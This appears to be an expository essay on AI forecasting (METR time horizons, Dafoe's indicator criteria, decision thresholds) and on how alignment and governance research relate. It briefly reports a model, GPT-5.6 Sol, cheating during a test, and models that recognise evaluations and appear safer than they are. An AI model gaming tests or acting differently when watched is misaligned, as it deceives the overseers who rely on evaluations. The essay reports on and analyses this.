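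Alignment agendas mostly use forecasts as assumptions, to choose which future systems to prepare for. Soares and Fallenstein prepared for smarter-than-human systems, and the UK's Alignment Team for systems beyond AGI. The assumption affected which problems they chose, since someone who expects that people will always be able to check an AI system's work has little reason to study debate. Once the work is under way, the forecast matters less, because a proof about debate holds regardless of when superintelligence arrives. Exceptions include Karnofsky's suggestion that funders pay for forecasts of alignment experiments.

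### What makes a good forecasting target

A forecasting target is an event or measurement that people try to predict. Dafoe listed six properties to look for when choosing one. The examples of failure in this table are invented.

| A target should be | Meaning | A target that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | It signals an important economic, security or technical achievement | AI wins at an obscure board game |
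| Accurate | People see it when the important event is near, and otherwise don't | A test whose answers have leaked |
| Well specified | Judges can agree, from public evidence, whether it has happened | AI becomes "truly creative" |
| Somewhat probable soon | Forecasters are not nearly certain either way | AI runs a country by next June |
| Informative about the long term | People who predict it well also tend to predict distant events well | Next month's price of a chatbot |
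| Informative alongside the others | It adds to what the other targets show | A second exam that every model passes if it passes the first |

He put the second requirement in symbols. Let E mean that an important event has happened or nearly happened, and let Y mean that AI has reached the target. He wanted

P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1,

where the bar means "given." The first condition prevents missed warnings and the second prevents false alarms.

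Suppose a minister wants to know whether AI systems can attack a hospital's network without human help, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that they can. Her indicator is whether any model has passed a public hacking test. There is a 90% chance that one has if AI systems can carry out such an attack, and a 10% chance if they can't.

A model passes. The probability that AI systems can attack hospitals is now

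0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

Now suppose companies can game the test, perhaps by training models on old versions of it, so that the chance of a pass without the dangerous ability is 40%. The same result then raises the probability only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.32) = 0.36. If the minister would pay for emergency defenses at any probability above 50%, she should pay in the first case but not the second, although the test result is the same.

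Even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms when the event is rare. If the minister had started at 1%, a pass on the original test would have raised the probability to only about 8%. A second test can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Starting from the original 20%, passes on two such tests would raise the probability to about 95%. But if every model that passes the first test also passes the second, the second pass adds no information and the probability stays at 69%.

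### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known indicator of AI progress. It measures present systems and becomes a forecast only when somebody extends the trend. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls METR's chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, so it reaches governments. Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph* that the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts, has called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

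METR first pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, and times them. It then runs an AI system on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the curve as logistic, which means that the chance of success falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer. One can write it as

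p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how sharply success falls. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the system has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, a 50% chance on a 2-hour task and a 20% chance on an 8-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore only 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works alone, and the system usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

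METR introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) put the doubling time at four months.

The difference matters for long forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The horizon would have to double about 7.4 times to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The same chart can defensibly be read as showing a doubling every seven months, which would put that in the summer of 2030, or every four months, which would put it in the summer of 2028.

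### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR needs tasks that a model usually fails, as well as tasks that it usually passes, to estimate the 50% point. It had enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

Suppose, for simplicity, that all 31 long tasks take exactly eight hours and that b is 1. A model that solves 21 of them has a horizon of about 17 hours, and one that solves 25 has a horizon of about 33 hours. Solving four more tasks roughly doubles the estimate, and faulty scoring on a few tasks could do the same. The estimate also depends on b, which is hard to determine when a model fails so few tasks.

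Actual measurements below the limit were already this uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. He concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical accident.

In November 2026, METR published a new set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report's title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

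### Dafoe's requirements applied to the time horizon

The time horizon is relevant because software engineering is a large part of AI research. It is less informative about other work. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. A minister who wants to know when AI will replace office clerks should therefore not rely on results from programming tasks.

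It also does well on near-term probability. Companies release new models every few months, so forecasters who predict the next horizon soon learn whether they were right.

Time horizons are imprecise because nobody knows exactly how long a task takes a person. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in these times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the times as large as the differences between the people METR timed would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

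The doubling time is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's analyses. If every recorded time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Even an error of 2.3 times shifts a forecast by only about five months if horizons double every four months. An error that grows with the length of the task, however, would change the doubling time. For example, METR may have used more skilled people to time its harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked for the data to check.

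Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Lee's figures, models went from 4 minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, mostly within the easier range. They then went from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months. If Fithian is right, the later progress is more impressive than the earlier progress.

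Another indicator might compensate for these faults, but the obvious candidate, the Epoch Capabilities Index, mostly repeats the information in METR's time horizons. The index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR tested, a rise of about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a rise in both is much weaker evidence than a rise in two independent indicators would be.

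### Gaming and real work

The main doubt is about accuracy, because a model might reach a long horizon while the important event, such as AI taking over most AI research, is still far away. In Dafoe's terms, P(Y | not E) may be too high.

One reason is that the scores can be gamed. In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. *how to game the metr plot* pointed out that the topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on them, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that a six-year trend, which other datasets also show, does not rest on 14 tasks. That is a good defense of the trend but a weaker defense of any single measurement. Models can also cheat during the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

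A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are cleaner than most work. A program can score them automatically, and they rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes that are hard to undo. METR has acknowledged these differences, but Witkin thinks they mean the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

AI companies have since published data on their own work. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Such large gains in seven months are hard to reconcile with Witkin's view that the chart has no connection to real work.

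But the agents are far from reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for impossible tasks and faulty tools. At Google, the figure was about nine minutes. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave 80% horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam added that the gap at OpenAI had grown between June and October.

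Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. On Naam's figures, applying the full factor of ten would still leave gaps of about 3.3 and 4.1 times, or roughly two doublings. He considers the original gaps too large for this difference to explain.

The size of the gap matters less for forecasts than whether it keeps growing. If horizons on real work double every four months, a 33-fold gap means a delay of about 20 months. If they double only once a year, the same gap means a delay of five years. The companies have released less than a year of data, measured by methods they chose, so it is too early to say which rate is closer to the actual one.

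### Expert panels and scenarios

Another way to forecast is expert elicitation, which means collecting and combining specialists' judgements by a set procedure. Unlike a survey about which safety practices experts favor, a forecasting survey produces answers that anyone can eventually compare with what happens.

In a fictional example, an institute asks a panel of AI experts when AGI will arrive, and defines it as AI that does every desk job better than most professionals. The median expert gives a 70% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median estimate for the year is 2060.

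A reader could easily mistake 2060 for the date by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. It is the median only if AGI arrives this century. Combining the experts' two medians gives about 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% by 2060, so their overall median would be later. (This is rough, because the medians may come from different people.)

The panel's question is relevant and fairly well specified, since it includes a definition of AGI and identifies who will judge. But nobody will be able to score most answers for decades, so the institute also asks about the near future. For example, the experts might predict the next year's benchmark results, and AI might do much better than they expected.

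Whether this makes 2060 too late depends on Dafoe's fifth requirement, that people who predict the target well also tend to predict distant events well. If experts misjudge benchmarks because they underestimate how fast AI research moves, their AGI forecasts are probably too late as well. If benchmarks improve faster than AI gets better at ordinary jobs, experts could misjudge the benchmarks and still be right about when AI will be able to do those jobs. Naam's data makes the second explanation plausible, but a forecaster whose predictions have been too late several times should probably move her dates somewhat earlier.

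Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of when a technology will arrive. Dafoe recalled that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later.

Forecasters can also write a scenario with dates in it. AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a fast takeoff in which, by late 2026, AI can do software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027, tasks that take over a year. The project's leaders have since updated these forecasts. The dates are only for software tasks, so they don't show when AI could do every desk job. An AI system could do a year's programming and still be worse than a good lawyer or teacher at their work.

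The AI 2027 scenario looks too fast on one indicator and too slow on another. Naam found that its task lengths were more than 100 times those at which AI succeeds 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. But METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded in November that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this is several months ahead of the scenario.

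Both findings could be right. AI might greatly speed up research by doing many short tasks under supervision, long before it can do a long one alone. In that case, the length of task an AI system can do alone is a poor indicator of how fast AI research is moving, and a government that waits for AI to do long tasks alone would notice the speed-up late.

The cause of the speed-up is also in dispute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and attributed most of it to AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Progress that depends on spending would slow when funding runs short, whereas progress driven by AI could keep accelerating.

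### How a forecast enters a decision

Anthropic has a rule with a threshold that shows what an error in a forecast can do. The threshold is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

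In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe that its models had reached the threshold. METR then estimated that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report and from Anthropic's rules that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

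METR's estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which lies in the middle of the estimated range. The answer also depends on whether the threshold's wording counts only AI's contribution, which METR put at about 80% of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours. If it does, a doubling of pace counts as only about 1.8 times the earlier pace, just short of the threshold. Benchmark scores were one of METR's main pieces of evidence, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their estimated growth as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders cannot check much of the other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most convincing.

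Suppose a company with the same rule needs 18 months to build its safeguards. It forecasts crossing the threshold in October 2028, so it plans to start in April 2027. In fact it crosses in October 2026. If it notices and starts immediately, the safeguards will be ready in April 2028. In the 18 months without them, the company will make as much progress as it would have made in about three years at the old pace. If nobody measures the speed-up and the company keeps to its plan, it will go two years without safeguards and make about four years' worth of progress.

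The opposite mistake would probably do much less harm. If the company finishes the safeguards in October 2026 but does not need them until October 2028, it has paid for two years of security and monitoring that it could have postponed. Its researchers have had to put up with the safeguards during that time, and some of the equipment may be out of date.

When being late is so much worse than being early, the best date to plan for is earlier than the median. Suppose each month without safeguards causes nine times the loss of each month of having them too soon. The company minimizes its expected loss by finishing by the date at which the chance of having already crossed the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Moving that date a month later would save one unit with a probability of 90% and lose nine units with a probability of 10%, so the expected gain and loss cancel out.

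Someone who applied this to the survey that Dafoe cited in 2018 would have aimed to be ready by about 2028, even though the surveyed experts thought it 75% likely that the event was more than two decades away. Decision-makers therefore need to see the early part of a forecast as well as its median. A company with these costs can learn very little about when to finish from a median alone, such as the fictional panel's 2060.

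A threshold at least lets people correct a bad forecast when they take the measurement, but a fixed date stays the same unless somebody with authority changes it. California's register of AI auditors takes effect in 2029, and that date won't change automatically if dangerous systems arrive in 2027.

### Policy that works across many futures

A critic could reply that governments should not plan around dates at all. Forecasts of AI have often been badly wrong, forecasters disagree widely, and the best indicator becomes unreliable just when the answer matters most. On this view, a government should look for measures that work reasonably well whatever happens, such as incident reporting or better computer security in hospitals.

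In an invented example, a government can start a crash program now, build a larger program slowly, or set up reporting now and expand it when an agreed indicator reaches a threshold. Each plan is scored by how much it would achieve, after costs, if dangerous AI arrived in a given year.

| Plan | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2035 | Arrival in 2050 | Largest shortfall from the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
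| Crash program | 80 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Slow program | 0 | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| Reporting now, expansion later | 60 | 60 | 50 | 20 |

The third plan is never the best, but it is always within 20 points of the best. A government with no idea of the date might reasonably choose it.

The government can still use a forecast to check that choice. With these scores, the slow program has a higher expected value than the third plan if the chance of arrival in 2028 is below about 14%. The crash program can do better than the third plan only if that chance is above 50%. The third plan is therefore the best choice for estimates between 14% and 50%, so two advisers who put the chance at 20% and 45% don't need to resolve their disagreement. An adviser who puts it at 5% would choose the slow program instead, and more research on the forecast could then be worth funding.

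The critic's strongest point is that many disputes about dates don't affect the decision. A governance researcher should find out which ones do before trying to settle them.

But a flexible plan still depends on forecasting, because the government needs an indicator to decide when to expand, and that indicator has to meet Dafoe's requirements. If companies can game it, the government may expand unnecessarily or learn to ignore it. If it misses dangerous systems, the third plan is no better than reporting alone.

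The warning also has to come early enough to act on. Anthropic observes that AI capabilities can advance in months, while regulation, insurance and infrastructure take years to respond. Suppose an indicator moves six months before inspectors are needed, and the government needs three years to train them. It must start two and a half years before the indicator moves, based only on a forecast. It may also have to wait for a policy window before it can fund the training.

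Governments have limited staff and money, so they have to prioritize even among measures that would help in every future. Suppose one team can write a reporting rule in a year or set up an inspectorate in three, but cannot do both at once. If dangerous systems are two years away, only the rule can be ready in time, so the team should write it first. If they are three years away, the team can finish either one but not both, and has to decide which would prevent more harm. If they are ten years away, the order hardly matters. To choose, the team needs only a rough estimate of whether it has closer to two years or ten.

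## Work that fits both kinds

Inspectors can't check where a country keeps its AI chips until engineers give them a way to do it. Projects to develop such methods are hard to classify as alignment or governance research. Some projects should fall in between if the two fields differ only in degree, but not if they differ in kind.

There are at least four ways to tell the fields apart. One could ask whether a project studies an AI system or the institutions around it, who will use the result, which methods the researchers use, or whether the test of success depends on who is judging.

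A typical project falls into the same category under all four criteria. A proof about debate counts as technical alignment because it concerns AI systems, anyone with the training can check it, developers would use it, and mathematicians produce it. A study of whether to license large training runs counts as governance because it concerns a law, succeeds if it helps a legislature decide, and draws mostly on economics, law and political science. Other projects count as alignment under some criteria and governance under others.

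### Technical AI governance

Many of those projects belong to technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel and Bucknall, 2024) defines as technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI. The paper describes three uses for it. Suppose a government bans exports of certain AI chips to a rival country. Researchers could estimate how many chips smugglers are getting through, which would show whether the government needs to do more. They could assess whether a proposed remedy, such as random warehouse inspections, would find many of the missing chips. They could also design a chip that reports its location, which would give the government a new way to enforce the ban.

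The paper had more than 30 contributors. They sorted the problems along two dimensions, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a summary by the European think tank interface. The first is the technical target, which can be data, computing power, the models themselves or their use in the world. The second is the capacity that a governing body needs. The example questions in this table are invented.

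| Capacity | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating how safe, fair and effective a system is | Does a hospital's AI system work as well for older patients? |
| Access | Letting outsiders examine models and data without exposing secrets | Can a university study a company's training data without copying it? |
| Verification | Checking that a developer has followed a rule | Is the company running the same model that the auditors approved? |
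| Security | Protecting systems from theft and tampering | Could a thief copy the model without setting off an alarm? |
| Operationalization | Turning an aim into standards and procedures | What must a company do to show that its tests are "adequate"? |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how people build and use AI | How fast is the number of large training runs growing? |

Reuel and Bucknall call these open problems, and many of them fit the term once they are specified. But they are on the list because of a policy need. For example, officials who enforce an export ban have to know which country a chip is in, though nobody needs that information to train a better model on it.

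Reuel and Bucknall do not expect this work to make AI systems safer directly, or to solve governance even if researchers finish the whole list. Similarly, interface warns that a purely "techno-solutionist" approach is unlikely to succeed.

Researchers have since written narrower lists and taken on harder problems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists 16 challenges for models whose parameters anyone can download. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check compliance with limits on AI research itself, which is probably harder to observe than a data center. It acknowledges that people who want to evade the limits could use the work as a guide.

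It is also clearer now which tools are nearly ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 chip-based mechanisms. Most of the highly feasible ones help with monitoring or administrative enforcement. The mechanisms an international treaty would need most, such as meters on chips and proofs of how a developer trained a model, are still in research and development.

*Beyond Training* (2026), which is about governing AI systems while people use them, instead gives top priority to turning existing verification methods into products. Some computing hardware can already produce signed evidence of what it is running, but the company that offers the model still has to pass this evidence on to its customers. That requires a business decision and some ordinary engineering, and more research would not help much with either.

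### Four cases

The four projects in this table show how differently the criteria can classify the same project. "Technical" means closer to a typical alignment project, and "social" means closer to a typical governance project.

| Project | What it studies | Test of success | Main user | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving where AI chips are | Technical | Technical | Social: export officials and treaty inspectors | Technical |
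| Testing a model for dangerous capabilities | Technical | Both | Both: developers and regulators | Mostly technical |
| Submitting a safety case to a regulator | Both: the model and the company | Mostly social | Social: the regulator | Both |
| Choosing the values in a model's constitution | Both: people's values and the model's behavior | Social | Technical: the developer | Mostly social |

A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply reaches a server in Sydney after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have traveled at most 1,500 kilometers each way, so the chip can't be in Beijing, about 9,000 kilometers away. A slow network can make a chip look farther away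 than it is, but a cheat can only make it look closer by getting the key, or something that can use it, nearer to the server.

Engineers can test the method by paying experts to try to steal the key, much as they would test a chip that monitors compliance with a treaty. Officials still have to decide what to do about chips that respond slowly or not at all. If network faults cause 1% of 100,000 compliant chips to fail the check each month, inspectors will have 1,000 false alarms to investigate every month.

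This project is technical by every criterion except who uses it, but it is not alignment research, because knowing that a chip is in Sydney doesn't show whether the model running on it does what its users intend.

Researchers can test a model for dangerous capabilities with an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. Suppose 30% of novices with the model can plan a workable cyberattack, compared with 20% of those without it. Other researchers can repeat the study to check the difference of 10 percentage points, but an experiment can't settle whether that difference is too much, and a developer and a regulator may disagree about it.

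The measurement may also be wrong. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on texts describing evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that a model that recognizes a test can look safer than it is. *Position* (2026), a paper on this kind of testing, argues that observing a model's behavior cannot verify the safety claims that governance now requires. It proposes extending companies' voluntary arrangements with outside testers so that the testers can also examine how models work inside. Understanding how a model works inside is a familiar alignment problem, but here the need to solve it comes from governance.

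A safety case that a company submits to a regulator has to cover the company as well as the model. Even if a monitoring program catches 99% of dangerous outputs, the system is unsupervised at weekends if nobody reads the alerts then. Computer scientists can measure how many outputs the program catches, but someone who understands organizations has to find out what the staff do with the alerts.

A safety case succeeds in one sense when the regulator accepts it, but acceptance does not show that the system is safe, because a regulator can accept a bad argument or reject a good one.

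Some developers write a document, often called a constitution or specification, that describes how a model should behave, and then train the model to follow it. Engineering teams use the finished document, as they do most alignment research, but choosing what to put in it is mostly a question of ethics and politics.

Curtis and colleagues point out that formal methods for combining people's preferences cannot settle who has a say, how to measure what they want, or how to combine the answers. For example, a company might ask three equally large groups whether its model should refuse medical questions, answer them with warnings, or answer them fully.

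| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Refuse | Warn | Answer fully |
| Parents | Warn | Answer fully | Refuse |
| Patients | Answer fully | Refuse | Warn |

Two of the three groups prefer refusing to warning, two prefer warning to answering fully, and two prefer answering fully to refusing. Whatever the company chooses, a majority would rather have something else. If it decides that patients have no say, both remaining groups prefer warnings to full answers, which eliminates full answers. The company can settle the matter by choosing a voting rule or choosing who votes, but no experiment will show which choice is correct.

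Three of the four criteria therefore put the chip location project and the constitution in different fields. Sorting by user makes the chip project governance and the constitution alignment, while sorting by method or test of success roughly reverses this. Sorting by what they study separates them less clearly, because a constitution concerns a model's behavior as well as people's values. The two fields differ by degree and in several respects.

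The difference is sharper for single tasks than for whole projects, as it was for open problems and decision-relevant questions. The most important criterion for sorting whole projects depends on the purpose. A funder looking for competent reviewers should sort by method, while a researcher deciding whom to consult should start with the people who will use the result.

### An agenda that spans the divide

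*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. It covers technical research and excludes policy research. Its three parts are on assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. The part on control includes monitoring the wider AI ecosystem and helping society withstand disruption. The contributors called technical solutions necessary but not sufficient for safety.

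A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition in July, with contributors from 13 countries. It made societal resilience a fourth part of the agenda, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. This part covers incident reporting, defenses against cyber and biological attacks, and ways to identify AI agents. The new edition also gives more attention to models that resist oversight or recognize when someone is testing them, and to open-weight models, which the contributors estimated to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing risks from agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs.

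The other addition is a guide that sorts the research a second time, by policy area. A legislator interested in child safety can find data filters, detection tools and studies of harm in one place, although the main report spreads them over several chapters. On that subject, the contributors considered the science fairly mature and thought the main obstacles were standardization, adoption and safeguards that people can easily remove. The same research can therefore be listed as technical problems for engineers and as policy concerns for officials.

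Policy research was still officially out of scope in 2026, but the priorities include finding out why companies fail to apply safeguards they already have, which is a question about organizations. Another section covers institutions for AI agents, including markets, contracts and reputation systems. Both topics are closer in subject to governance than to technical alignment. The contributors seem to have excluded recommendations about which laws to pass more consistently than research on institutions.

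The contributors also left some of the hardest choices to politics. They wanted agreed risk thresholds, for example, but did not decide who should set them or what should happen to a company that crosses one. They wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability as well as better methods, but they did not design those incentives. Leaving these choices open probably made agreement easier, since researchers from American and Chinese institutions can agree that the world needs better tests without agreeing on how to punish a company that fails one. The contributors did not all agree even on how to rank the research priorities.

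### What goes wrong between the fields

One complaint about separate agendas is that technical researchers can produce a good fix without asking whether any institution will use it, and the preventable incidents support this. The opposite complaint is that governance researchers and legislators rely on tools that do not exist.

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked for such gaps in policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China. The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). At the time, nobody had a method to verify whether a company was training a large model. The act also requires companies to evaluate the riskiest models, but many risks had no evaluation. Under another provision, training data should have appropriate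 statistical properties, with attention to bias, but researchers had no generally accepted way to decide what counts as fair.

Reuel and colleagues warned that badly designed rules could burden researchers and favor large companies without making anyone safer. They recommended more research on the missing tools and more technical experts in government.

A law can be useful even before a tool exists to check compliance. Tax authorities can't observe every cash payment, but people report much of their income because they might be caught and fined. A duty to report large training runs could work similarly and might give engineers a reason to build the tool. A treaty between rivals is less likely to work this way, because no higher authority can search a country's data centers or fine its government.

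In a 2024 agenda, Curtis and colleagues tried to bring the two sides together. They treat an AI system as part of a larger "sociotechnical" system of people, institutions and machines. Their 15 proposals fall under effective governance, understanding AI systems, and improving AI's effects on society. The proposals cover liability law and support for whistleblowers as well as research on interpreting what a model is doing. One proposal is to study AI accidents together with the circumstances in which people were using the system, much as plane crash investigators look at the airline's training as well as the engine.

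Even this agenda leaves out politics, because Curtis and colleagues dropped suggestions that did not involve new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured. That rule makes sense for a research agenda, but it means that combining the fields' research would not by itself get anything adopted.

### Is alignment neither solvable nor sufficient?

Großmann goes further and argues that the goal of alignment is misguided. His argument runs roughly as follows.

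1. Human values and intentions do not give AI developers a single, fixed target.
2. Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex AI system will meet it wherever people use it.
3. Even systems that meet their targets can do harm when they interact with one another and with society.
4. Alignment therefore cannot make society safe by itself, and waiting for a solution could delay other measures that people already need.

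The claim about values is well supported. People disagree, change their minds, and may come to want different things because of the AI systems they use. Großmann also warns against calling a system misaligned just because something later went wrong. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its developers might have been delighted. It would make little sense to call that system misaligned decades later because language models had done harm.

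His solution is to judge a system by a target that people have fixed in advance. But developers can do this and still revise the target every few years, as legislatures revise laws, because each version is definite enough to test the current model. The claim counts against solving alignment permanently, but much less against having a usable definition of it.

Großmann bases his claim about guarantees partly on theorems about computation. Some of them show that no general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently expressive system, whether it satisfies a given safety property. He concedes that these are worst-case results and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. No program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop running, but people routinely prove that particular programs stop. Developers might likewise find a type of AI system that is easier to verify. Nobody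 has shown how to verify the largest models, so Großmann may be right in practice for now, but the theorems do not show that verifying them is impossible.

He also points out that rare failures add up. A model that fails once in a million uses will fail about ten times a day if people use it ten million times a day. This may be tolerable if each failure is a bad restaurant recommendation, but not if each one helps somebody make a weapon. Developers therefore need very low failure rates for some uses, and they have to know which uses those are.

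Großmann would put more effort into monitoring AI's effects and making institutions resilient. These measures can't guarantee safety either, and he himself argues that monitoring cannot reliably detect harm. If imperfect institutions are worth improving, so is imperfect alignment. He accepts this when he calls alignment an important form of risk control, a more moderate position than his paper's title suggests.

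His claim that alignment is insufficient is the most convincing, although some of the experiments he cites are weak evidence for it. In one, models trained to follow Claude's constitution worked together in simulated organizations. They met business goals better than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. As he admits, none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so their collective failures might have come from faults that each model already had.

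His predictive policing case, which needs only one simple system, is a better example. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and software sends the only patrol to whichever has more recorded offenses. The patrol finds one offense a day wherever it goes. If one district starts with 11 recorded offenses and the other with 10, the first will have 111 after 100 days and the second will still have 10. The police will have learned nothing about the second district, even though the software followed its instructions.

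An alignment researcher could reply that the police wanted to reduce crime, so a properly aligned system would have told them that their records were misleading. That would help if the system understood the problem and the police listened. But a perfectly obedient system could still serve a police chief who wanted an excuse to patrol one district, and making it follow his intentions more closely would not protect the people who live there.

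Großmann's conclusion that society needs other measures is therefore sound, but few of the agendas he might be criticizing contradict it. His main example of the opposite view is a statement from MIRI that AI development should stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem. But MIRI's governance team also studied misuse, war and permanent dictatorship, which a technical solution to alignment would not necessarily prevent. The Singapore contributors had said outright in 2025 that technical solutions were not enough.

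### Why keep the agendas separate?

Separate agendas let people specialize. The university researchers who repaired the theorem about debate needed to understand the mathematics, and studying export law first would have helped them little. The agenda by Curtis and colleagues covers 15 subjects in about as many pages, so it can introduce liability law or interpretability, but an expert in either would learn little about their own field from it.

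Separation also protects clear tests. If a funder judged a proof partly by whether ministers liked its implications, a false theorem with popular implications might be rated above a true one without them. Conversely, a funder who wanted every governance project to have a test as clear as a proof would fund many studies of chips and few of why governments break treaties.

The two groups can keep these advantages and still talk to each other. The failures that Reuel and colleagues found came from a lack of contact between people who write rules and people who know what engineers can build. Technical experts inside government can provide some of that contact, and interface recommends that AI safety institutes do their own research on technical governance and that policymakers work with technical experts to define feasible objectives.

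How much contact the two fields need depends on how progress in one affects the other. Dafoe wrote in 2020 that progress in one can sometimes replace progress in the other. If governments or companies manage competition better, developers have more time for safety work, and if safety work becomes easier, competition is less dangerous. At other times, progress in one helps the other, as when a better way to verify compliance makes an international agreement possible.

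Suppose either a new alignment method or an agreement to slow down would be enough to prevent a disaster, and each has an independent 20% chance of arriving in time. The chance that at least one arrives in time is 36%. Raising one of the two chances to 40% increases the total to 52%, and raising both increases it to 64%. The second improvement adds less than the first, so the two groups can mostly work from separate research agendas without losing much.

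Now suppose a treaty only works if engineers can verify it and governments sign it, again with an independent 20% chance of each. The chance of success is 4%. Raising one of those chances to 40% makes it 8%, and raising both makes it 16%, so the second improvement adds twice as much as the first. Engineers who spend five years on a monitoring device that no government would allow into its data centers add nothing to the treaty's chances. Engineers and negotiators should discuss what inspectors may see and what a device could detect before they design the device or draft the clause.
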